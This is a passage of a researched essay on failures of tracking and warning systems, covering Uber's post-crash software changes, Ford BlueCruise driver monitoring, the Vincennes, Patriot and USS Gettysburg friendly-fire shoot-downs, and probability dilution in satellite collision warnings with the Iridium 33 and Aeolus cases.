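Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could change from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on.

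Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other situations, because Uber had changed the software with this crash in mind.

The company also reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car needs less than a third as much distance to stop from 25 mph as from 45, so the software can wait for more evidence before it has to brake. So the result doesn't show that Uber could have done without the delay in Tempe.

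Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. In guidance issued in July 2018, Pennsylvania asked for either a second operator or enhanced training for tests above 25 mph. Another developer has since acquired Uber's unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

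### Gaze alerts in Ford's hands-free system

Drivers of ordinary cars now supervise automation too. On approved highways, Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed for a hands-free driver, who must watch the road and take over when necessary. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 in which 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people.

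BlueCruise uses a camera to follow the driver's gaze and alerts the driver after five seconds of looking away from the road. The advantage over a collision warning is that this alert doesn't depend on detecting the hazard, so it still works when a tracker misses a stopped car.

However, any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would never get an alert, despite looking away 96% of the time. The driver in the first crash, in San Antonio, came fairly close to this pattern. He received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact and apparently looked up each time. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds and otherwise mainly at the console screen, where he was probably following directions to a charging station. The system rated him as attentive and gave no further alert.

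In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and had probably been using her phone. The NTSB found that the camera system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

A rule that triggered an alert after five seconds of looking down would have done little in Tempe. The operator's last look down began about six seconds before impact, so the alert would have come with about one second left, just as she looked up on her own. The rule would have been more useful earlier in the trip, when a supervisor or the system itself could have reacted to a pattern of long glances.

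Ford made a trade-off similar to Uber's to limit false alarms. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving, because they can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars. Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it requires high confidence from both radar and camera. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to react to a stationary car when approaching it at high speed at night. That left the driver as the only safeguard, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

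The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars detect short distractions that add up over time, and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone instead of the road. It also asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. A stricter rule would also cause nuisance alerts, because Ford's system counts only a gaze through the windshield as attentive. A driver who repeatedly checks the side windows in heavy traffic could get the same warning as one reading a screen.

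## The Vincennes and Patriot shoot-downs, where tracks and labels misled the crews

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter in a dive, but the ship's tracker kept an accurate history of the airliner, which shows it climbing steadily until the missiles hit. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber's software discarded the history of a pedestrian whom its sensors kept detecting.

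The tracker was part of Aegis, a classical radar system that can follow many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, whose findings appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the tracks and the operators' button presses.

### A climbing airliner and a reported dive

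When the radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns fouled, and the ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to aim another. Equipment fell in the combat information centre, where the crew worked with the displays. Seven minutes and five seconds after the first detection, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. He had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

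The tapes and the crew's memories disagree about the altitude:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 (one operator); 7,700 (another) |
| 12 | 12,370 | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 (one operator); 10,000 and falling (another) |

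The Pentagon's first public account followed the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an aircraft diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Some of the memories probably date from after the impact. Several people remembered 7,800 feet, and the inquiry traces one of these memories to the falling aircraft, which passed that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit. But this can't explain the reports of a descent that Rogers received before he fired. Those reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the others over a voice circuit. The altitudes on this circuit were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. After that, the coordinator reported that it was losing 1,000 feet per mile.

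The inquiry suggests that he may have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two figures on his own screen. The rate of descent fits this explanation well, because anyone who took miles for thousands of feet would have heard a descent of exactly 1,000 feet per mile as the aircraft closed from 11 miles to 10 and then 9. The coordinator also remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 miles.

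Senior officers disagreed about whether the error mattered. Crowe thought the altitude probably did not settle the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. According to the inquiry, the first such report came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. But the coordinator remembered making it when the airliner was 11 miles away, which is about where it was when Rogers decided. If his memory was right, the report can hardly have had time to influence Rogers.

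### A military code from the airfield

The F-14 label came instead from a radio identification code. Military crews send aircraft a radio query called IFF (identification friend or foe), and transponders answer with codes in several modes. The airliner answered in mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use, and Aegis recorded no other mode for this track. But the identification supervisor briefly saw code 1100 in mode II, which intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced it to the crew.

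He had read it from a separate IFF indicator, which displayed replies from a limited area around a selected aircraft. The area stayed fixed as the aircraft moved. According to the inquiry, he selected the airliner as it took off and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner was several miles away, but the indicator was still picking up replies from the airfield, which military aircraft also used. Atmospheric conditions that day could have allowed a reply from an aircraft on the ground to reach the ship. If that happened, the supervisor made a data association error by hand, attaching one aircraft's reply to another aircraft's track.

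An operator then tagged the track "F-14" on a large display, and Vincennes reported an F-14 to its headquarters. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The crew had airline schedules, but the flight was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure.

The crew had another reason for suspicion besides the wrong code. Standing orders required crews to mark every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator had already marked this one that way. Crowe argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label. Crist ordered that the guidance on tracks from Iran be corrected.

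### Track number 4474

Ships in a group share their tracks over a radio data link, and each track has a four-digit number so that everyone can refer to the same aircraft. Vincennes numbered the airliner 4474. About a minute later another US ship, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Aegis software correctly merged the two tracks, keeping the number 4131 and dropping 4474. About three minutes later the British ship HMS Manchester joined the link, and 4474 reappeared as the number of a friendly strike aircraft 100 to 120 miles to the south-east.

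The inquiry recorded these changes but gave them little weight. In his Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) makes them a central part of the explanation, relying partly on interviews with Rogers. In this account, Rogers asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away, unaware that its number had changed. Someone typed 4474 on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The console then showed data for the other aircraft, an A-6 attack jet descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. Aegis did not alert operators when it renumbered a track.

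Fogarty had considered and rejected a similar explanation. He found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the link during the period, and concluded that a "track crossover problem did not occur". This does not rule out Rogers's account, because 4474 belonged to the two aircraft one after the other. The software followed both aircraft correctly, unlike in an identity switch, but a person who remembered the old number could still get the wrong aircraft.

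The tapes support part of the account. One operator called up track 4474 for five seconds during the minute in which the airliner passed the 20-mile mark. The console would have shown 11,900 feet and 448 knots, while the airliner was at roughly 8,000 to 10,500 feet and never exceeded 385 knots. Two operators later recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots, and a third recalled a peak altitude of 12,000 feet at 25 miles. These figures fit the A-6 much better than the airliner. An operator who heard 11,900 feet and then saw the airliner's true altitude of 10,000 feet could also have concluded that it was descending.

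However, the same screen would have shown that the A-6 was 110 miles away in a different direction. The system also dropped 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked it up. According to the inquiry, the false altitude reports to Rogers started only at about 15 miles, when the system had probably already dropped the number. But one operator remembered the descent starting earlier, between 25 and 20 miles, which fits Rogers's account better.

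Dotterway also calculates the correlation between altitude and distance in the ship's data, which is −0.293 with the reading for 4474 and −0.997 without it. The difference confirms that the reading came from a second aircraft, which was already clear from its distance and direction. It doesn't show that anyone passed the figures on to Rogers.

Rogers said the track number was only part of the explanation, and he had an interest in an explanation that put less blame on his crew. The reused number may well have caused some of the false figures. But the steady descent of 1,000 feet per mile is easier to explain if someone confused distance with altitude.

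### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

USS Sides was about 18 miles east of Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the airliner harmless and turned his attention to another aircraft. He based his judgment on how far away it would pass, the absence of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and precedent. Two of his operators thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. They said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's tactical response, but he did not remember hearing it.

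Two crews therefore reached different conclusions about the same aircraft from largely similar data, which suggests that the tracker's output alone did not cause the mistake. However, the captain of Sides was not directing a gun battle, and he could dismiss the aircraft partly because it was flying towards Vincennes rather than his own ship.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot software itself misclassified an aircraft. Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose main task in that war was to protect troops from ballistic missiles. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

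The Tornado had just begun descending towards its base when the Patriot display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery. Patriot's software identified such missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending jet could meet them. The British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would have increased the risk of missing an unexpected type of missile, but might have prevented this misclassification.

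The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had passed a check before engine start but had since developed a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit might not have displayed a warning. The airmen had checked their switches and had no reason to think anything was wrong. Missiles don't answer IFF queries either, so the fault made the Tornado look more like a missile.

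The battery could query aircraft in the encrypted mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counts this as a contributory factor. However, if the IFF had lost power, both modes would probably have failed from that common cause.

Better communications might have helped more. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the air traffic, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly despite its silence.

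The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Unlike the one-second delay in Tempe, this delay would probably have saved two lives. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. The Ministry of Defence reports that they were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on how to recognise false alarms.

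### A jet classified as a ballistic missile

Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance and published a short summary of its classified report. According to the summary, the system had classified one of the two aircraft as an attacking anti-radiation missile and the other as an attacking ballistic missile. Since the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile.

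This error is stranger than the one in Kuwait. A jet descending towards its base can resemble an anti-radiation missile, but a ballistic missile's path is very different from a jet's. The false missile track may have come from bad position or speed data, and not just from overly broad criteria. The public summary does not explain how the error happened, but it describes a general weakness in combining tracks, because the forces lacked communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the aircraft.

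Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged the missile defence a substantial success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But those two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 missiles and aircraft combined. Conflict alerts have the same base-rate problem, except that the result there is an alarm rather than a missile launch. About 60 Patriot units were watching the same traffic, so the system had millions of opportunities for a mistake.

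The board found that mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended repairing the IFF system and adding other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published procedure for returning to base, but that the planners had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

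The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, and operators learned to trust the software. But the crew in Kuwait made the decision to fire themselves, and they agreed with the software. More control would have helped them only if they had also had information that the software had not used in its classification, such as other units' tracks or the routes of returning aircraft, and enough time to use it.

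### The dispute over machine, crew and display

Fogarty's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on its data. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the crew's reports reflected "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced they know what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. The coordinator was sure that the aircraft was an F-14 and was reportedly yelling by the end. Expectation also played a part in the Washington tower, but on Vincennes it may have changed the figures that people reported.

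This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it could account for almost any mistake that made the aircraft look more threatening. The two specialists also arrived only after the formal hearing had closed. Dotterway considers stress less important than the crew's failure to distinguish the airliner from the A-6, and attributes that failure to a lack of corrective feedback.

Others put more of the blame on the machine and the people who commissioned it. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents, including the Vincennes and Patriot shoot-downs, to flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software. It also covers the destroyer USS John McCain's collision with a tanker in 2017. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The argument is strong for the Tornado, since the criteria in the Patriot computer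 were far too broad for Iraq. It is weaker for Vincennes because Aegis had the right altitude, although it renumbered a track without alerting anyone.

Crowe defended Rogers's decision, but after visiting a mock-up of the Aegis system he recommended that its large displays show vital data separately from other data. The large displays could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on the operators' consoles, alongside course, speed, distance and other data. The display showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. The airliner was inside the airway but more than three miles from its centre, and Rogers treated this as evidence against its being a civilian flight.

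Rogers was watching the gunboats on his display and relied on his air warfare officer for the aircraft's altitude. The officer relied on the operators' voice reports. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. Crist criticised the officer because a glance at the console in front of him would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* also reports that the officer was criticised for not verifying what he told the captain.

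Crist's point is fair, but a procedure that depends on one busy person checking a number is fragile. The officer also had to report to headquarters by radio, and the inquiry found that this made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently. It recommended relieving officers in his position of that task, adding an option to show altitude on the large screens, and providing a way to make the IFF indicator follow a selected aircraft. Crowe suggested that the screens also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

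Such an indication would have shown the whole room that the coordinator was wrong, whether he had misread a number, looked up the wrong aircraft or seen what he expected. The altitude error is therefore the strongest case for blaming the display and procedures. But a better display might not have prevented the shoot-down, because the aircraft would still have been approaching without answering the ship's warnings. It would not have helped the Patriot crew either, because their screen clearly showed the wrong classification. The US think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the Patriot incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures, in its introduction to a report by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience in air and missile defence.

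### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody died or suffered major injuries. The jet it hit was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after an attack on Houthi targets in Yemen, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ship mistook it for an incoming missile. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) adds that one of the pilots saw the cruiser's missile rise as he was descending towards the carrier, much as the Tornado in Kuwait had been descending towards its own base.

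The Navy released its 152-page Gettysburg investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, which Seawaves reprinted, mentions a lack of integrated training opportunities. In 2005 the Defense Science Board called for better identification equipment, a better shared picture and changes in training. The Gettysburg findings concern a different system but also involve both equipment and training.

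In 1988, Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. The Gettysburg investigators, by contrast, found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at multiple levels could have prevented the shoot-down, according to Task & Purpose. Rogers faced an unidentified aircraft from an Iranian airfield, whereas the Gettysburg crew had reason to expect friendly jets because their own carrier was nearby and its aircraft were returning.

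The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire. Air Force Times reports that commanders saw the danger too late to use it that night.

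## Satellite collision warnings, where worse tracking can lower the computed risk

Satellite operators usually have days to respond to a collision warning, whereas the Vincennes and Patriot crews had minutes, so they can often wait for better tracking before they decide. But most of them use the computed probability of collision, and beyond a certain point, greater uncertainty about where the two objects are lowers that probability.

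### From radar pass to warning message

Ground radars and telescopes can observe an orbiting object only when it passes through their field of view. Between passes, classical tracking software predicts the object's path from gravity, air drag and other forces, and the uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. Satellites are only metres across, but *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) puts the uncertainty at hundreds of metres for most predicted close approaches, and at kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

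US military squadrons track nearly 50,000 man-made objects (U.S. Space Forces - Space, *How S4S-CJFSC supports human spaceflight, NASA*, 2026). Their software looks for objects that will enter a box around a satellite. For a group of NASA satellites about 700 km up, the box measured 0.5 km vertically, 17 km along the orbit and 20 km to the side (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, 2019). When the software finds such an object, the satellite's operator receives a conjunction data message with the time of closest approach and the predicted position, velocity and uncertainty of both objects. Updates typically follow three times a day during the week before the closest approach.

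The operator computes a probability of collision from the message and compares it with a threshold, often 1 in 10,000. NASA, the European Union's tracking service and the French and Japanese space agencies all do roughly this, according to *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024). NASA typically has to commit to a manoeuvre about two days before the closest approach. The manoeuvre should bring the probability well below the threshold, and Iridium, which runs a fleet of communications satellites, aims for about 3 in a million.

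### How to compute the probability

Objects in low orbit usually pass each other so fast that one can treat their paths as straight lines during the encounter. Whether they collide then depends only on their offset in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. The software models each object as a sphere and combines the two position uncertainties into one. The spheres collide if their true offset in this plane is less than R, the sum of their radii.

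Let d be the estimated miss distance, and suppose the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in both directions of the plane. The probability density at a distance d from the centre of the distribution is

f(d) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

If R is much smaller than σ, the density is nearly constant across the circle in which a collision occurs. The circle has an area of πR², so the probability of collision is

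P ≈ πR² · f(d) = (R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

Take a combined radius of 20 metres and an estimated miss distance of 200 metres:

- At σ = 50 metres, P ≈ 0.08 × exp(−8) ≈ 0.00003.
- At σ = 141 metres, P ≈ 0.01 × exp(−1) ≈ 0.0037.
- At σ = 2,000 metres, P ≈ 0.00005 × exp(−0.005) ≈ 0.00005.

(At 50 metres the approximation is a little low, because σ is only two and a half times R. The exact value is 0.000035.)

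Only the second probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. An operator would therefore not manoeuvre at σ = 50 metres or at 2,000 metres. At 50 metres the tracking is good enough to show that the objects will almost certainly miss, but at 2,000 metres it shows very little. As σ grows, the first factor in the formula, R²/2σ², falls because the probability spreads over a larger area, while the second factor rises because the 200-metre gap is smaller relative to the uncertainty. Their product peaks at σ = d/√2, which is 141 metres here. The decline beyond the peak is known as probability dilution.

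Dilution also limits how high P can be. P is highest when the estimated miss distance is zero, where P ≈ R²/2σ². Setting this equal to the threshold of 1 in 10,000 gives σ = 20/√0.0002, or about 1,414 metres. If σ is larger than that, P stays below the threshold even for a predicted direct hit.

One can also calculate how often an operator would miss a real collision. Suppose the two objects are heading for a dead-centre hit. Tracking errors will usually make the estimated miss distance larger than zero, and the chance that it exceeds d is exp(−d²/2σ²). This is also the second factor in the formula for P. The chance that P stays below the threshold is therefore the threshold divided by the ceiling:

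| σ (metres) | P if the estimated miss is 200 metres | Highest possible P | Chance that a direct hit stays below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00003 | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| 141 | 0.0037 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 100% |

Balch and colleagues did a similar calculation for a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, above which NASA treated an approach as high risk. The threshold would catch 91% of direct hits when σ is ten times the combined radius, 65% when it is 20 times, and none when it is more than about 34 times. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that last limit is a σ of only about 170 metres.

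### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is a symptom of a general problem with using probabilities to describe uncertainty about a fixed fact. Two satellites either are or aren't on a collision course, and the randomness is in the measurements. If a faulty thruster pushed one of the satellites in a random direction, a larger spread of possible paths would make a collision less likely, but recomputing the orbits from worse data doesn't change whether the satellites will collide.

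The false confidence theorem applies to methods that turn noisy data into a continuous probability distribution for an unknown quantity. For any such method, there is a false statement about the quantity to which the method assigns at least 99% confidence at least 99 times in 100. The same is true for any other confidence level and frequency below 100%.

The proof uses a region around the true value. Because the probability density has a finite height, one can make this region so small that it almost always receives less than 1% of the probability. The false statement "the true value lies outside this region" then almost always receives more than 99%. More data do not prevent this, because one can always draw a smaller region.

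The theorem proves only that such false statements exist, and in most fields nobody would have a reason to ask about them. Balch and colleagues accept that researchers have to check case by case whether the affected statements matter. They matter for satellites because a collision means that the true offset lies within a circle of radius R, which is tiny compared with the usual tracking uncertainty. When two satellites are about to collide, poor tracking will therefore lead to a high computed probability that they will miss.

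Balch and colleagues conclude that computing the probability of a non-random event is generally unsafe. The satellite example supports the narrower conclusion that a probability can be a reasonable estimate of how often collisions happen and still be useless as a warning. Of all pairs of objects tracked as poorly as those in the last row of the table, perhaps one in 20,000 or fewer will collide. But an operator who waits for the probability to exceed 1 in 10,000 will get no warning of those collisions.

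As an alternative, they propose drawing an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with a known confidence, and acting when the two ellipsoids overlap. Worse tracking then produces larger ellipsoids and more warnings. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, at least one of the two will fail to contain its object in no more than 0.227% of encounters. If operators resolve every overlap, this is also the maximum share of encounters that can end in a collision. The actual share would be far lower, since nearly all encounters are misses. An operator warned several days before the encounter can first collect more tracking data, which may shrink the ellipsoids until they no longer overlap.

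### NASA's case for staying put

Hejduk and colleagues, who work on NASA's collision avoidance programme, accept the mathematics. They compare the problem to two cars somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but only because few pairs of cars are. A low collision probability calculated from poor data therefore doesn't show that a satellite is safe.

But Hejduk and colleagues also think that an ambiguous track gives operators no reason to move a satellite. A thruster can stick during a manoeuvre, and a science satellite stops collecting useful data until it is back in its normal orbit, so operators need positive evidence of danger before they manoeuvre. Satellites already fly among roughly 500,000 pieces of debris of 1 cm or larger, of which the military tracked only about 22,000 in 2019. If a new radar detects thousands more pieces but can't locate them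 well, the danger is the same as before. Hejduk and colleagues think operators who accepted that danger shouldn't now have to dodge every ambiguous track.

This comparison has a weakness. Operators can do nothing about a fragment that nobody tracks, whereas more measurements may resolve an ambiguous approach. The argument from cost is stronger. Hejduk and colleagues took about 11,000 close approaches of 12 NASA satellites from records for 2017 and 2018 and applied three rules to those with diluted probabilities:

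| Days before closest approach | Standard probability above 1 in 10,000 | Maximum probability above 1 in 10,000 | Overlap with a 95% ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 | 33 | 75 | 335 |

The maximum probability, which Salvatore Alfano proposed in 2005, is the highest value P could reach if better tracking reduced σ without changing the estimated miss distance. For the example with σ = 2,000 metres, it is 0.0037, or 37 times the threshold. Hejduk and colleagues object that new measurements normally change the miss distance too. They thought operators might cope with a rule based on the maximum probability at the time, but not once new radars had multiplied the number of tracked objects. They considered the overlap rule too burdensome with or without the new radars, and recommended treating a diluted probability like any other.

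If the records cover both years in full, 335 manoeuvres would be about 14 per satellite per year. SpaceX's Starlink satellites now make about three times as many. How many is too many therefore depends on the satellite and on how much of the work is automatic. Fourteen a year could still be excessive for a science mission that has to interrupt its observations each time. Hejduk and Snow complain in their 2024 paper that many proposed replacements for the probability of collision only outline the theory.

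### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, 2009

On 10 February 2009 the working communications satellite Iridium 33 and the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 collided over Siberia, the first known collision between two satellites. Kelso's *Analysis of the Iridium 33-Cosmos 2251 Collision* reports that the US tracking network had catalogued 1,366 pieces of debris by late August.

All 14 reports on Kelso's public website that week predicted a close approach at the time of the collision. The predicted miss distance varied between 117 metres and 1.8 km. In the last report, about two hours before the collision, it was 584 metres, and the approach ranked 152nd. Iridium's satellites had more than 1,000 predicted approaches within 5 km that week, and nothing distinguished this one from the rest.

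The website used simplified orbits that the US government published without any stated uncertainty. Shepperd's *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251* puts their error at 1 to 2 km even before anyone projected them forward. The satellites had a combined radius of about 20 metres, as in the worked example. If each satellite's position had an error of 1 km in both directions, σ would have been about 1,414 metres, and the computed collision probability would only just have reached 1 in 10,000 even for a predicted direct hit.

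Better data existed but was split between two organisations. The US military had accurate orbits for both satellites but did not publish them, and Iridium knew that its satellite would fire a thruster twice that morning to rejoin its group. The burns, at 07:10 and 08:00 UTC, raised the orbit by only 8.3 metres. But a larger orbit takes longer to complete, so with each revolution the satellite fell about 80 metres further behind where it would have been without the burns. By the time of the collision at 16:56, it was roughly 400 metres behind.

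Shepperd, who works for Iridium, later used archived data to calculate the probabilities that each side could have computed. All of them use the military's track of Cosmos 2251:

| Data used for Iridium 33 | 7 February | 9 February | 10 February, after the burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military track | Practically zero | Practically zero | 1 in 2,000 |
| Military track plus Iridium's planned burns | Practically zero | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 900 |
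| Iridium's track with its filter's own uncertainty | 1 in 90 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 14 |
| Iridium's track with enlarged uncertainty | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 13 |

The low values in this table come from stated uncertainties that were probably too small, which puts them on the opposite side of the peak from dilution. The military data gave a standard error of less than 3 metres for Iridium 33's height, while Iridium's enlarged uncertainty assumed 20 metres. Even after Shepperd added the burns, the two predicted paths were still too far apart in height for the smaller error to explain the gap. He suspects that the orbit models left out a force, such as the pressure of sunlight, but he can't rule out a wrong estimate of Cosmos 2251's size.

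On 10 February the military's own collision probability would have risen above the threshold because of missing data. Its analysts discard measurements from before a known manoeuvre, and the shorter record gives a larger uncertainty. Discarding data can therefore raise or lower the computed probability, depending on whether the uncertainty is below or above the level at which the probability peaks.

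Shepperd concludes that sharing data would have prevented the collision, even without later technical advances. The table supports him, although on 7 February only the enlarged uncertainty would have revealed the danger. Iridium could have acted on the warning with little extra effort by changing a routine manoeuvre that it had not yet carried out. After the collision, Iridium began sending its planned paths to the military, which checks them against its accurate catalogue and returns the results.

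### Aeolus and Starlink 44, 2019

Ten years later the tracking data reached both operators, but one of them did not see an important message. In late August 2019 US data indicated that Aeolus, a European satellite that measured winds, might collide with SpaceX's Starlink 44 on 2 September. ESA (2019), the European Space Agency, gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 28 August | ESA contacts SpaceX, which says within a day that it has no plan to act |
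| Thursday 29 August | Probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 for the first time |
| Sunday 1 September | Probability reaches about 1 in 1,000, and ESA decides to move Aeolus |
| Monday 2 September, 10:14 to 10:18 UTC | Aeolus fires its thrusters to climb 350 metres |
| Monday 2 September, 11:02 UTC | Predicted time of closest approach |

SpaceX's statement, printed in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, gives the collision probability on 28 August as about 1 in 50,000. SpaceX and ESA both thought a manoeuvre unnecessary then. The probability later rose to 1 in 600, but a bug in SpaceX's on-call paging system kept its operator from seeing the messages about the increase. SpaceX said it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

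The tracker and the alert rule worked, and the fault affected only the link to one of the two people who had to decide. It caused no harm because ESA could act alone. ESA also had reason to expect Starlink 44 to stay on its predicted path, since SpaceX had said it would. If SpaceX had changed its mind and moved the satellite while its operator was missing ESA's messages, the two manoeuvres could have cancelled each other out.

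Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said that "no one was at fault" but called negotiation by email archaic. Collision probabilities often rise as tracking improves and σ shrinks towards the value at which the probability peaks, then fall sharply in the last day or two. Even at 1 in 600, the satellites would almost certainly have missed each other, but ESA had to commit before it could find out.

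### Automatic manoeuvres

Starlink satellites now avoid collisions automatically. According to a filing by SpaceX (2026) with the US communications regulator, they manoeuvre when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with the industry standard of 1 in 10,000. They also manoeuvre under some criteria based on miss distance. They made 207,152 collision-avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. The older satellites averaged about 36 per year each and the newer ones 46.

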